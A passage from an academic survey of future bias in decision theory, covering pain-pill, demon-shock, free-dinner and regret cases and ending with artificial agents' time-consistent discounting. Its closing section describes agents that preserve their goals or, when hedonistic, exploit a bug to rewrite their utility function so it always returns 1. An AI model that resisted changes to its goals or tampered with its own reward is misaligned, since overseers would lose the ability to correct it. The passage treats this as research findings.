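If she expects on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill, Monday's pill narrows the gap from 120 minutes to 60. If she expects to take Wednesday's pill, Monday's narrows the gap from 180 minutes to 120. Either way, Monday's pill narrows the gap by an hour and adds only one minute of expected pain, so she takes it. On Wednesday, that day's pill narrows the gap by an hour without adding any expected pain, whether or not she took Monday's. Taking each pill is therefore a strictly dominant choice, meaning that she prefers it whatever she does about the other pill.

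On both days she would rather take neither pill than both, but she never gets to choose between those two. On Monday she can't control what she will do on Wednesday, and by Wednesday she can't undo Monday's pill. Dougherty points out that her preferences on the two days form a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

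With these pills, the same reasoning applies to anyone who gives past pain less than three-eighths of the weight of future pain, not only to someone who gives it no weight at all. But the amnesia is essential. If the patient remembered on Wednesday whether she had had surgery the day before, she would know which course she was on and would have no gamble to insure against. People rarely forget hours of their own agony, so hardly anyone is likely to face this choice in real life.

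She could avoid the loss if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. Dougherty replies that binding would equally protect people with circular preferences. So if the possibility of binding excuses the patient, it also excuses people with circular preferences, which most philosophers would find hard to accept.

The claim that being a pain pump is irrational is open to the same doubts here as it was for near bias. If it is true, the fault may lie in risk aversion, in future bias, or only in having both. Dougherty "somewhat hesitantly" blames future bias. The only reason he can find for the bias is that a past pain is over and done with, and he considers that reason circular. But he doubts that anyone could be indifferent between a root canal in a minute and one already finished, and he admits that he can't explain why the intuition in favour of the bias is so strong if it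 is mistaken.

### Is it rational to insure against pain?

Greene and Sullivan also think future bias is irrational, but they object to the risk aversion in Dougherty's case. It usually makes sense to insure a house because money matters more to people who have little of it. Losing the whole house is far more than a thousand times as bad as losing a thousandth of its value, so a homeowner can reasonably pay a premium higher than her expected loss. In Dougherty's case, however, the fifth hour of pain hurts exactly as much as the first.

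On the standard theory, a rational person maximizes expected utility. If she prefers four hours of pain for certain to an even chance of three or five, the theory implies that she counts adding a fifth hour as worse than adding a fourth. For example, she might count x hours of pain as x² units of badness. Four hours then come to 16 units, and the gamble averages 17 (the average of 9 and 25). But this treats five hours of pain as 25 times as bad as one hour, when it is only five times as much pain. Greene and Sullivan think this way of valuing pain is irrational.

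Podgorski has two answers. The first is that someone would have to show that reason requires people to mind pains in proportion to how bad they are, and followers of Hume deny that it does.

His more important answer is that utilities can be interpreted in two ways. They can measure how good or bad a person thinks outcomes are, or, as is common in economics, they can just be the numbers that best predict what she will choose under uncertainty. A patient may believe that five hours of pain are exactly five times as bad as one, and also dislike gambling with pain. The squares would predict her choices just as well, but they wouldn't measure how bad she thinks the pain is. Lara Buchak's alternative to the standard theory allows a rational person to be sensitive to risk itself, apart from how she values the outcomes.

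This second answer deals with the charge that the patient misjudges her pain, but it doesn't show that accepting a worse expected outcome to reduce risk is rational. Dougherty's main argument for that is that if robust risk aversion were irrational, it would also be irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit from the sale. Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller (2023), in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, reply that the customer may profit too. A loss from which she can't recover often destroys her ability to earn, so it can cost her much more than the value of the burned property, and a policy can raise her expected wealth even if the company profits. An extra hour of surgery has no such consequences in Dougherty's story, so one can defend fire insurance without defending Monday's pill.

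A weaker kind of risk aversion would also avoid the problem. Someone who reduces risk only when she gives up nothing by doing so would take Wednesday's pill and refuse Monday's, so her expected pain would not increase. Dougherty mentions this possibility but says it would be surprising, because buying ordinary fire insurance would then be irrational.

### Blaming only the combination

When preferences run in a circle, each of them is acceptable and only the combination is irrational. Dougherty considers saying the same about future bias and risk aversion, which would let people keep the intuition that each is permissible on its own. He worries that this is ad hoc, because everyone can see what is wrong with circular preferences but he can't see what is special about this pair.

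Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller answer that his own argument explains the clash, and they find it no harder to follow than the argument that a person with circular preferences will lose money. If arguments of this kind are enough to explain why some preferences clash, we have an explanation in both cases. If they aren't, we have no explanation for circular preferences either. But circular preferences are clearly irrational together, so a combination of preferences can be irrational even if we can't explain why. Either way, we can't conclude that one of the patient's two attitudes is irrational by itself.

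This reply seems to succeed. The patient loses out by insuring herself in opposite directions on different days, which she does only because she is both future-biased and risk-averse. A future-biased person who doesn't mind risk would refuse Monday's pill, and a risk-averse person who is neutral between past and future would refuse Wednesday's. The reply is less helpful to someone who has both attitudes, because she still has to give one up and the reply doesn't show which.

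Another possible reason to blame future bias is that it violates a principle called preference reflection, on which people should now prefer whatever they expect to prefer later. A future-biased patient prefers the late course on Monday, even though she knows that by Wednesday she will prefer the early one. Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller reject the principle, as do Brian Hedden and Elizabeth Harman. In an example based on Hedden's objection, Annie can walk to the swamp or to the headland, and she knows that she will be glad of whichever walk she takes. According to the principle, she should prefer the swamp if she predicts that she will go there, and the headland if she predicts that she will go there instead. Her prediction about what she will do would then be a reason to do it, which is absurd. Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller take more seriously the fact that future bias also combines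 badly with an aversion to regret. Someone who already thought that one preference in each bad combination must be irrational would have some reason to suspect future bias, since it is part of each.

They also tested whether people would take the pills, giving a version of the story to 100 philosophy undergraduates and keeping the answers of the 75 who passed all the comprehension checks. At the start, 92 per cent of these preferred the late course, which had two fewer hours of pain. The table gives the percentage who made each pair of choices.

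| | Took the second pill | Refused the second pill |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first pill | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Refused the first pill | 20.0% | 30.7% |

The researchers had expected most people to take both pills, but 49.3 per cent took the first and 45.3 per cent took the second. They conclude that about half of the students were risk-averse, about half were future-biased, and a quarter would end up as pain pumps. The two choices showed no association. If people with one attitude had tended not to have the other, that would have been some evidence that they sensed a clash. Future bias also did not look more dangerous than risk aversion. Of the 37 students who took the first pill and the 34 who took the second, 19 took both.

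The choices probably don't measure either attitude well. The second pill leaves the expected pain unchanged, so a future-biased student who didn't mind risk had no reason to take it, and if she refused, the researchers would have counted her as not future-biased. The four groups are also so close in size that 75 people choosing at random could easily have produced them. The researchers found somewhat less future-bias than most simpler studies did, and they suggest that the complicated story may have reduced it.

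### Shocks that a present choice controls

*Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (Tarsney 2017) describes a choice between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future that doesn't depend on the chooser's attitude to risk. In Podgorski's version, a demon has given Tim thousands of equally painful electric shocks over several days, and Tim has lost count. Before letting him go, the demon offers him a button that will give him one last shock. He adds that a minion with a time machine is about to go back to the start of the ordeal. The minion will be told to give Tim 10,000 shocks before today if Tim presses the button, and 10,005 if he doesn't.

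If Tim gives past shocks a weight *a* and future shocks a weight of 1, pressing the button has a value of −10,000*a* − 1 and refusing has a value of −10,005*a*, so he refuses if *a* is less than one fifth. A neutral person presses the button, because 10,001 shocks are better than 10,005. So future bias can affect what a person does, contrary to Moller's claim, and it makes Tim choose more pain.

Tim doesn't travel in time, so the demon's earlier shocks are in his own past as well as the world's. He is therefore choosing between pain he has already been through and pain he hasn't. This matters because people seem to dread an operation in the Middle Ages if they have yet to go back and undergo it.

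Tarsney uses the case to argue about what could justify future bias. A common defence is that future bias is a useful rule of thumb, because people can affect the future but not the past. This doesn't justify Tim in ignoring his past, since he can affect it. According to Podgorski, Tarsney nevertheless finds it reasonable for Tim to refuse the last shock. If it is reasonable, future bias needs another justification, and the other standard candidate is the passage of time. Tarsney concludes that philosophers who deny that time passes may have to revise their attitudes to past and future experience considerably.

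His argument depends on the judgment that Tim may refuse, and people are divided about that. *Future bias in action* based its survey about alien Predictors on Tarsney's case. When refusing meant a hundred extra shocks in the past, people were more likely to say that they would refuse the future shock than that refusing was the better choice. The researchers suggest that many people could see the appeal of neutrality but still felt the bias. Perhaps fewer would object to Tim's five extra shocks, but a defender of the argument can't assume that most people share Tarsney's reaction.

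### How Tim ends up with 10,004 shocks

Tim isn't yet worse off by his own standards. He has more shocks in total, but after his decision he has none ahead of him, which is what he wanted. Podgorski adds an earlier offer that changes this. On the first day, the demon offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim agrees to two additional painful shocks at the very end, after his decision about the button. The table counts the painful shocks Tim receives.

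| Early offer | Button | Before the decision about the button | After it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Presses | 9,997 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Rejects | Presses | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Accepts | Refuses | 10,002 | 2 | 10,004 |
| Rejects | Refuses | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005 |

On the first day, the three shocks and the two shocks are all in the future, so Tim accepts. Days later he refuses to press the button, because he cares more about one future shock than about five past ones. He ends up with 10,004 painful shocks, instead of the 10,001 he would have had if he had rejected the offer and pressed the button.

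That alternative is better for him from both points of view. On the first day he wants the smaller total. After his decision about the button he wants fewer shocks still to come, and the alternative would have left him with one instead of two. He would also have had two fewer in the past, if he cares about those at all. In effect, he exchanged three early shocks for two late ones and then one late shock for five early ones.

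A neutral person does better still. He accepts the early offer, since he too prefers two shocks to three, and then presses the button, for a total of 10,000. That result would have left Tim with three shocks to come after the decision about the button, but he can't take comfort in having avoided it, because rejecting the early offer and pressing the button would have left him with only one.

Tim, like the patient, can't avoid the loss by foreseeing his later choice. Even if he knows on the first day that he will refuse to press the button, he prefers a total of 10,004 to one of 10,005, so he accepts the early offer. When he comes to the button, refusing spares him one future shock whether or not he accepted. The case has the same structure as the two pills, but here future bias produces the loss without risk aversion. Tarsney himself doubts that such losses show irrationality, because people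 whose preferences simply change can suffer them too.

### A version without time travel

Time travel may be impossible, and Podgorski acknowledges that a reader may suspect that it creates problems for theories of rational choice whether or not anyone is future-biased. Tarsney also has a version without time travel, modelled on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969. In the usual telling, you can take an opaque box alone or with a clear box that holds $1,000. An extremely reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

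According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. That means taking one box, since people who do so almost always find the million. According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects, treating whatever you can't influence as fixed. That means taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in the opaque one. *Can you control the past?* favours taking one box, but illustrates the case for taking both with a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she will tell you that taking both leaves you richer.

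We can apply this to Tim by replacing the minion with a prediction. Before the ordeal, the demon predicted whether Tim would press the button. The demon then gave Tim 10,000 shocks if he predicted that Tim would press it and 10,005 if he predicted that Tim wouldn't. We assume that the demon's predictions are almost always right. The table shows what Tim does at the end.

| | Neutral | Absolutely future-biased |
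|---|---|---|
| Follows evidential decision theory | Presses | Refuses |
| Follows causal decision theory | Refuses | Refuses |

If Tim is neutral and follows evidential decision theory, he presses the button because pressing adds one shock but is strong evidence that he has had five fewer. If the demon's predictions are right with probability p, pressing lowers the expected number of past shocks by 5(2p − 1). This is more than the one shock it adds whenever p is above 0.6, so the demon doesn't have to be very reliable. A dialogue called *Newcomb University* satirizes this reasoning. In it, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor and explains that this is for the visitor's own sake, to reduce the expected number of shocks the visitor receives.

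If Tim follows causal decision theory, he reasons that pressing the button can't change how many shocks he has already had. Pressing would add one more, whether he has had 10,000 or 10,005. A friend who had kept count would tell him not to press in either case, even if she cared about his past pain as much as his future pain. So future bias makes no difference to what he does.

The early offer doesn't change this. A neutral Tim who follows causal decision theory accepts two late shocks in place of three early ones, and then refuses to press the button. If the demon predicted this, Tim receives 10,004 painful shocks, as many as he would if he were future-biased. A causal theorist who also rejects examples about time travel can therefore deny that future bias is to blame for the loss.

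## Scheduling a free dinner, and regret

Tim and Dougherty's hospital patient lose out over a series of choices, so a defender of time-slice rationality can say that each choice was reasonable at the time. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan look for a mistake in a single choice about something more ordinary than a demon's offer.

On Monday morning Jack wins a free meal at an expensive French restaurant, which he can take on any night through Sunday. Every night suits him equally well, and the meal will be equally good and equally certain whenever he goes. He goes on Monday night and enjoys it. But he is future-biased, so on Tuesday morning he would rather have the meal ahead of him than behind him, and he regrets not having booked a later night. He would have had the same regret after any night except Sunday, because no later night was available.

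"Regret" here means only preferring that one had chosen otherwise, so Jack can regret a choice without feeling miserable or blaming himself. Greene and Sullivan combine this definition with a principle they call Weak No Regrets. Under this principle, if a person has full and accurate information about the effects of her options, it is "rationally permissible for her to avoid options she knows she will regret" in favour of options she knows she will never regret. Jack may therefore choose Sunday.

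Greene and Sullivan think the same reasoning would take him to Sunday even if the food were much worse by then, because once the better dinner is over he will wish he still had the worse one to come. In their own example of this, Billy can have two cookies now or one later. Sullivan (2014), in *Time Biases*, an online essay that came out before her book of the same name, makes it 100 cookies now or 10 in an hour. The argument has these steps:

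1. People may avoid an option they know they will regret in favour of one they know they will never regret.
2. A future-biased person knows that he will regret taking a pleasure before the last opportunity, and that he will never regret taking it at the last opportunity, even if it is worse by then.
3. So if future bias is rational, he may put the pleasure off until the last opportunity, even if it is worse by then.
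4. It is irrational to put off a pleasure in this way.
5. So future bias is irrational.

One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise instead. Sullivan keeps it because she thinks people may plan around the preferences they expect to have, and may try to satisfy all of them.

### Regretting the worse dinner

Podgorski objects that the second premise is false when the later dinner is worse. Suppose Monday's dinner is worth 10 and Sunday's is worth 6. If Jack books Sunday, he regrets it immediately, because both dinners are still ahead of him and he has chosen the worse one. The table compares the two dinners at three times, first for a man who gives past pleasure no weight and then for one who gives it a weight of 0.4.

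| When he compares them | Past weight 0 | Past weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Prefers Monday's (10 against 6) | Prefers Monday's (10 against 6) |
| Tuesday morning | Prefers Sunday's (0 against 6) | Prefers Sunday's (4 against 6) |
| The following Monday | No preference (0 against 0) | Prefers Monday's (4 against 2.4) |

Each man will at some point regret whichever option he chooses, so the principle doesn't imply that either may choose Sunday. Greene and Sullivan could count only regrets that come after the first dinner would have ended. But Podgorski thinks avoiding regret is a plausible aim only if it includes regret from the moment of choice onward. Sullivan's own reason for the principle supports Podgorski, since Jack's plan is supposed to satisfy his future preferences, and his preference on Monday afternoon is one of them.

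Her cookie example is less open to this objection. If the 100 cookies are available only immediately, someone who chooses the 10 prefers the 100 only at the moment of choosing. But then the argument works only against absolute future bias. Once the 10 cookies are also in the past, anyone who gives past pleasure some weight will wish he had eaten the 100. And if he does eat the 100, he'll regret it only if he gives past pleasure less than a tenth of the weight he gives future pleasure. Few people in the astronaut study had so strong a bias about pleasures.

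If all the dinners are equally good, the second premise is true but the fourth is doubtful. A temporally neutral person is indifferent between the nights, so a neutralist must allow Jack to choose Sunday. She can object only to his reason for choosing it, and wanting to avoid several days of regret doesn't seem a bad reason when the dinner is just as good. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* describes someone who accepts a slightly smaller treat to have it later. That is a real loss, but he would regret the smaller treat as soon as he chose it.

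Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, adds that if Jack had no deadline for his dinner, it would be rational for him to keep waiting. This doesn't follow from the principle, because without a last night he would regret whichever night he chose. Bnefsi, in *Future Bias and Regret*, makes the same point about Billy, who would regret eating his one cookie on any day if he could have waited longer. He proposes that when people will regret every option, they should choose the one they will regret least, which he takes to be the two cookies. His proposal doesn't help with Sullivan's 10 cookies, which come at a fixed time.

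Bnefsi also points out that Jack's regret is temporary. After Sunday, all the possible dinners are in the past and he no longer minds which night he chose. Bnefsi concludes that people may avoid permanent regret but not always temporary regret, and that Jack therefore has no reason to wait. That seems too strict, because even a minor regret lasting a week can settle a choice between equally good dinners if Jack gives up nothing to avoid it.

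### How much should regret count?

Most people would accept that someone may care about having a life she won't regret. Podgorski points out that she would normally weigh this against her other concerns, whereas Greene and Sullivan's principle allows avoiding regret to override them all. He uses Richard Pettigrew's Taste Pills case to show what is wrong with that.

A laboratory cafeteria has two set menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then serves the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate the sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less, then serves the ice cream. The pills change how much you want each dessert for its own sake, not just how much you enjoy it. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

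| Menu | Value of the dessert you get | Value of the other dessert | Do you regret your choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pill, then sorbet | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Second pill, then chocolate ice cream | −9 | −10 | No |

If you want to avoid regret, you will choose the second menu and eat something you hate. The principle permits this, but Podgorski thinks it is far from obvious that the choice is rational. He suggests that avoiding regret is a useful rule of thumb for people whose preferences stay the same, but may fail when people's choices change what they want or when their preferences shift over time, as future-biased preferences do.

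Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, offers a simpler counterexample to the version of the principle in Sullivan's book. One option gives you 11 units of good and a moment of pain, during which you regret your choice. The other gives you 5 units of good and no regret. The principle allows you to take the 5, which Timmerman finds clearly irrational. But if regret means preferring to have chosen otherwise, someone who prefers the first option will immediately regret taking the second, just as Jack would regret booking the worse dinner. The example therefore works only if regret is defined more narrowly.

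Timmerman's other criticism is more damaging. Sullivan also holds that a rational person prefers her life to go as well as possible from now on. On Monday morning this principle requires Jack to take the better dinner, and he can follow it whether he is future-biased or neutral. If it takes priority over the principle about regret, his future bias no longer leads him to the worse dinner. If it doesn't, Sullivan has to explain why a person may sometimes choose a worse future to avoid regret.

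### Regrets one endorses in advance

Podgorski suggests a narrower principle, on which it is rational to avoid a regret only if you are committed to endorsing it when you choose. This handles the Taste Pills case, because you don't hate sorbet when you choose your menu and so needn't endorse a regret that would come from hating it. Jack, by contrast, is already future-biased on Monday. If that commits him to endorsing the same bias on Tuesday, as Podgorski suggested about near bias, it also commits him to endorsing Tuesday's regret.

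The narrower principle improves the first premise but not the others. Jack endorses the regret he would feel on Monday about booking a worse dinner at least as much as the regret he would feel on Tuesday about having already eaten the better one. So every option still leaves him with a regret he endorses, and if the dinners are equally good, waiting until Sunday still does him no harm. It is also unclear what endorsement is. Jack might think on Monday that it will be reasonable on Tuesday to want a dinner still to come, without thinking that he should arrange his week around that wish.

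### An hour of pain for a lasting good

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, looks for a problem with future bias that doesn't depend on an aversion to regret or risk. He asks how much of some other good a person would exchange for a pain or pleasure, rather than comparing one pain or pleasure with another. His character Victoria is indifferent between five hours of past pain and one hour of future pain, and likewise for pleasure.

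Suppose a woman with the same time weights has two scars that a laser can permanently remove. The treatments each take an hour and are equally painful. She counts an hour of this pain as −10 when it is in the future, and therefore as −2 when it is past. Removing the scar on her face is worth 12 to her, and removing the one on her shoulder is worth 8.

| | Day before | Day after |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the face | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
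| Treat the shoulder | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

She has her face treated and declines the other treatment. The next day, the trade she accepted looks five times as good as it did before. She also wishes she had accepted the one she declined, because the pain would now be over and her shoulder would be clear. Yet she has learned nothing new about the pain, and she cares about the scars as much as before. Before the treatment, a benefit had to be worth more than 10 to justify an hour of pain, but the day after, anything worth more than 2 would have justified it.

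Pleasure has the opposite effect. Victoria chooses an hour of sunbathing over an hour of mowing the lawn, but once the hour is past she wishes she had a tidy lawn instead. In two other cases, this change in preference affects what she does. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank will be her fair share. When she finishes on Sunday, those five past hours matter to her only as much as one future hour, so she goes back to work. She then eats at a restaurant that asks customers to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she values its 50 minutes of pleasure at $50, but afterwards she values them at only $10, so she pays $10.

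Kauppinen describes a volunteer called Tom, who has the same problem as Victoria at the riverbank. Tom counts each hour of past work as a fifth of a future hour, so after his first five hours he thinks he owes another four. After nine hours, his past work counts as 1.8 future hours, so he thinks he owes 3.2 more. His total approaches 25 hours, the amount of past work he counts as equal to five future hours. If he gave past work no weight, he would never finish.

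Dougherty also reports a real example from Callender. In New York, strangers would sometimes clear the snow in front of a house without being asked and then ring the bell for payment. If they discount work they have already done, they will ask for less than they would have before starting.

### Why Dougherty thinks the rate must stay fixed

Dougherty objects to being willing to pay $50 before a meal and only $10 after it, when the meal was exactly as good as expected. He doesn't object to all changes of preference, or to paying after a meal. Any dollar Victoria spends now is one she won't have later, and her later self is as much Victoria as her present self. She should therefore decide how to spend it in a way she can continue to approve of. He thinks this requires her to compare the meal itself with what else the money could buy, regardless of whether the meal is past or future.

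He adds that people already do this. Someone who stays in bed on a Saturday morning, knowing she has chores to do, doesn't normally wish at noon that she had got up just because the pleasure is over. The experiments on fair pay support him only where people considered past and future work side by side.

A defender might accept a fixed rate between pleasures and money while still preferring pleasures to be in the future. Dougherty argues that this is inconsistent. Suppose a minute of pleasure is worth exactly $1 to Victoria, whether it is past or future, and compare three situations:

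- She has just had the minute of pleasure and has spent the dollar.
- She has no such pleasure, past or future, and still has the dollar.
- She is about to have the minute of pleasure and has spent the dollar.

At a fixed rate she is indifferent between the first and the second, and between the second and the third. If her preferences are transitive, she must also be indifferent between the first and the third. But those two differ only in whether the pleasure is past or future, so she isn't future-biased.

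The inference is valid if one accepts transitivity, so the dispute is about the fixed rate. Dougherty acknowledges that defenders of time-slice rationality reject requirements that connect different times. Future bias also may not be to blame for Victoria's behaviour. She could measure her fair share of the work by how unpleasant the hours were at the time, and still be glad that they were over. She goes back to the riverbank only because she measures what she has given by how much she minds it now. Dougherty would reply that this still leaves her with two different values for the same five hours, but it isn't clear that she needs a single value for both purposes.

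### Choosing an experience and undergoing it

In *Future-Bias*, Dorsey (2017) gives a qualified defence of future bias against Brink, Dougherty, and Greene and Sullivan. Bnefsi lists him among the critics who question whether it is always permissible to avoid certain regret, or whether the resulting plans are irrational. Kauppinen credits him with showing that intuitions about these cases are less firm than they seem. This doubt matters most for Victoria's sunbathing, because it isn't obvious that someone who has enjoyed a lazy afternoon makes a mistake if she would now rather have a tidy lawn.

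Kauppinen finds the cases fairly convincing, but he thinks they count against future bias only in people who act on their valuations. According to his principle, "Only Action Fixes Utility", if you act because you give an outcome a certain value, you must keep giving it that value unless you learn something new about it. If you never act on the value, it may change as time passes, at least for pleasures and pains. Jack chose Monday's dinner for its pleasure, so he must value it just as much on Tuesday, and then he has nothing to regret. For the same reason, Victoria has to keep her rate fixed and Tom can go home after five hours. Parfit's patient didn't choose his operation, so he may be relieved that it is over.

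The principle also protects the hospital patient whom Dougherty called a pain pump. She takes Monday's pill because she gives Tuesday's possible operation its full weight. The principle requires her to give it the same weight on Wednesday, so she refuses the second pill.

To answer the suspicion that he devised the principle just to fit the cases, Kauppinen says that his opponents' own arguments support it. Dougherty, one of those opponents, says that inconsistent preferences are a defect because they cause trouble when people act. Kauppinen also points out that people are already neutral between past and future actions that bring pride or shame.

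To test the principle, Kauppinen lets the patient choose between four hours of surgery on Tuesday and two hours on Thursday. She chooses Thursday and wakes on Wednesday, unable to remember whether she has had surgery. Kauppinen thinks she may feel a twinge of disappointment that the surgery is still to come, but that she shouldn't wish she had chosen Tuesday. If her mother had chosen Thursday for her, he thinks she would be permitted to wish her mother had chosen Tuesday. He doesn't find this difference odd, since people also feel differently about money they have earned and money their mother has given them.

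In another version, she chooses Thursday but learns on Wednesday that because of a clerical error she has already had the operation. Kauppinen allows her to be relieved, because her choice made no difference to what happened. But his principle as stated doesn't seem to allow this. She did act on the values she gave the two operations, and she learns nothing new from the error about how painful either one is. He would have to restrict the principle to choices that take effect.

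Even with that restriction, the principle leaves little room for future bias about pleasure. Podgorski describes leaving a cinema after a film he had looked forward to for months, and wishing it were still ahead of him. He bought the ticket because he expected to enjoy the film, so by Kauppinen's principle he must value it as much now as he did then, and has no reason to wish it were still to come. Most pleasures people look forward to are ones they chose in this way, but they rarely choose pain for its own sake. The principle therefore leaves much more room for relief that an unchosen operation is over than for sadness that a holiday is over.

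## Artificial agents whose goals refer to now

A designer can give a computer program a pure time preference by writing time weights into its goal, though Callender doubts that any person has such a preference. Suppose a program runs in steps numbered from 0. At step t it can collect a reward of t + 1 or wait, and it can collect only once. The table compares three versions that differ only in their goals.

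| Goal | Plan at step 0 | Plan at step 1 | Plan at step 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the present step and the next two | Collect 3 at step 2 | Collect 4 at step 3 | Collect 5 at step 4 | Never collects |
| Reward in any step up to step 10 | Collect 11 at step 10 | Collect 11 at step 10 | Collect 11 at step 10 | Collects 11 at step 10 |
| All reward, discounted by a factor of 0.7 a step | Collect 3 at step 2 | Collect 3 at step 2 | Collect 3 now | Collects 3 at step 2 |

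The program that looks two steps ahead has a rolling-horizon goal, which is a goal about the next stretch of time, starting from the present moment. At step 0 it gives a reward at step 2 full weight and a reward at step 3 none. At step 1 it gives both full weight, so it now prefers to wait for the reward of 4. Its ranking reverses because it keeps putting the reward off, whereas the near-biased woman's reversed because she became impatient. The program ends up with no reward, even though it learns nothing new and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

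The program with the dated goal does not have this problem, because its horizon stays at step 10 and it gains nothing by waiting past that step.

At step 0, the discounting program values the rewards at steps 0 to 4 at 1, 1.4, 1.47, 1.37 and 1.20, so it plans to collect at step 2. At step 1 it keeps to that plan, because it values the reward at step 2 at 2.1, compared with 2 for collecting immediately and 1.96 for waiting until step 3. At step 2 it collects the reward of 3, because the reward of 4 at step 3 is worth only 2.8 to it. Its weights depend on distance from the present, but it behaves exactly as if it had a dated goal that gave each step t a fixed weight of 0.7^t. Fixed weights could not produce the rolling program's rankings, because those rankings put step 2 above step 3 at one moment and below it at the next.

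### Which weights keep an agent to its plans

The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which time weights prevent such reversals in every environment that an agent might face. Their agent acts in steps, and each action brings an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They let the weights change as the agent gets older, so the agent has a separate list of weights for each step at which it makes a plan. Write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives at step k to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a constant α(k) such that

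d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every step t from k onward.

Each later list has to be a rescaled copy of the original, over the steps that remain. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it can't change a ranking. If a later list is not a rescaled copy, the relative weights of two steps have changed, and the agent's ranking of some pair of rewards will reverse, as the near-biased woman's did.

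In the example, the rolling program gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 1, 1 and 0 at step 0, and 1, 1 and 1 at step 1. No single multiplier turns one list into the other. The discounting program's weights for the same steps change from 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343 to 1, 0.7 and 0.49, which are the old weights divided by 0.7.

A designer can therefore choose almost any list of weights, as long as each weight stays attached to its numbered step. If the agent instead applies the same discount curve at every step, measuring delays from the present, the theorem implies that only an exponential curve keeps its preferences consistent over time, as Strotz had found for continuous time.

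### Why reinforcement learning uses a constant factor

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take, and designers usually discount later rewards by a constant factor γ per step. Without a discount or an end date, the total reward can be infinite, and the agent then cannot rank two plans with infinite totals. The example program would have no best plan, because it could always gain by waiting one more step. If the reward per step never exceeds 1, a factor of 0.99 limits the total to 100.

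A constant factor also simplifies the calculation. At every step, the value of a situation is the reward it brings now plus γ times the value of the next situation. The agent can therefore learn one value for each situation without tracking how long it has been running.

Lattimore and Hutter add that one can read 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the agent will stop existing. The alternatives are less convenient because a fixed end date requires the designer to know in advance how long the agent will run, and ordinary hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite.

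Theorists can give up a constant discount factor more easily than time consistency. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from exponential weights to other sequences of weights assigned to numbered steps, provided the sequences are time-consistent and fall faster than exponentially.

Many working programs, including some that play board games, nevertheless look only a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes serious inconsistency, because most strategy games don't reward endless delay. They also prove that, judged by the agent's original weights, the loss from its later changes of plan is at most about the sum of the differences between the lists of weights it uses from step to step. Rounding errors are therefore harmless over a short run, but Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which small differences add up to a loss close to that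 limit.

Cutting off a discounted goal after a fixed number of steps can be harmless for the same reason. If the program with a factor of 0.7 ignored everything more than two steps ahead, it would still collect at step 2. The rolling program has the same horizon but fails because it gives full weight to the last step within it, so a larger reward is always about to enter the horizon.

### Predicting one's own delay

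A rolling program can also do better if it predicts what it will do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves, and look for plans that no player has reason to abandon. The program in the example has exactly three such plans.

| Steps at which it would collect | What it gets |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 and so on | 1 at step 0 |
| 1, 4, 7 and so on | 2 at step 1 |
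| 2, 5, 8 and so on | 3 at step 2 |

Under the plan in the bottom row, the program collects at step 2 because it predicts that otherwise it would not collect until step 5, which is too far off to count. At steps 0 and 1 it waits because step 2 is close enough to count. The plans in the other rows are stable for the same reason. The program at step 0 does best with the bottom row, but a prediction that it will follow one of the other plans would also be self-confirming. Lattimore and Hutter take the lack of a single stable plan as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

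### What happens if the agent can change its goal

Suppose the rolling program can't count on a good plan, but at step 0 it can rewrite the goal it will have from step 1 onward. It uses its current weights, which cover only steps 0 to 2, to evaluate each possible goal.

| Goal from step 1 onward | What the program then does | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the next three steps, counted from each new present | Never collects | 0 |
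| Reward in steps 0 to 2, whatever the present step is | Collects 3 at step 2 | 3 |
| Reward in any step up to step 10 | Collects 11 at step 10 | 0 |

It therefore chooses to keep caring about steps 0 to 2. If it built another program to replace itself, it would give that program the same goal. It rejects the goal that would bring the largest reward, because at step 0 it doesn't value anything that happens at step 10.

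This result seems to conflict with a well-known claim about intelligent machines. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue that goal too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a set of theorems about agents that can rewrite their own policies or utility functions at any step. They found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent:

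- A realistic agent predicts how it will act after a change and judges the results by its current utility function. It makes only changes that do no harm by that function.
- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score.
- An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to changes in itself and may make a damaging one by accident.

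In one example, a chess program discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program makes the change and no longer values winning at chess. A realistic program keeps its original utility function because it predicts that the change would make it win fewer games.

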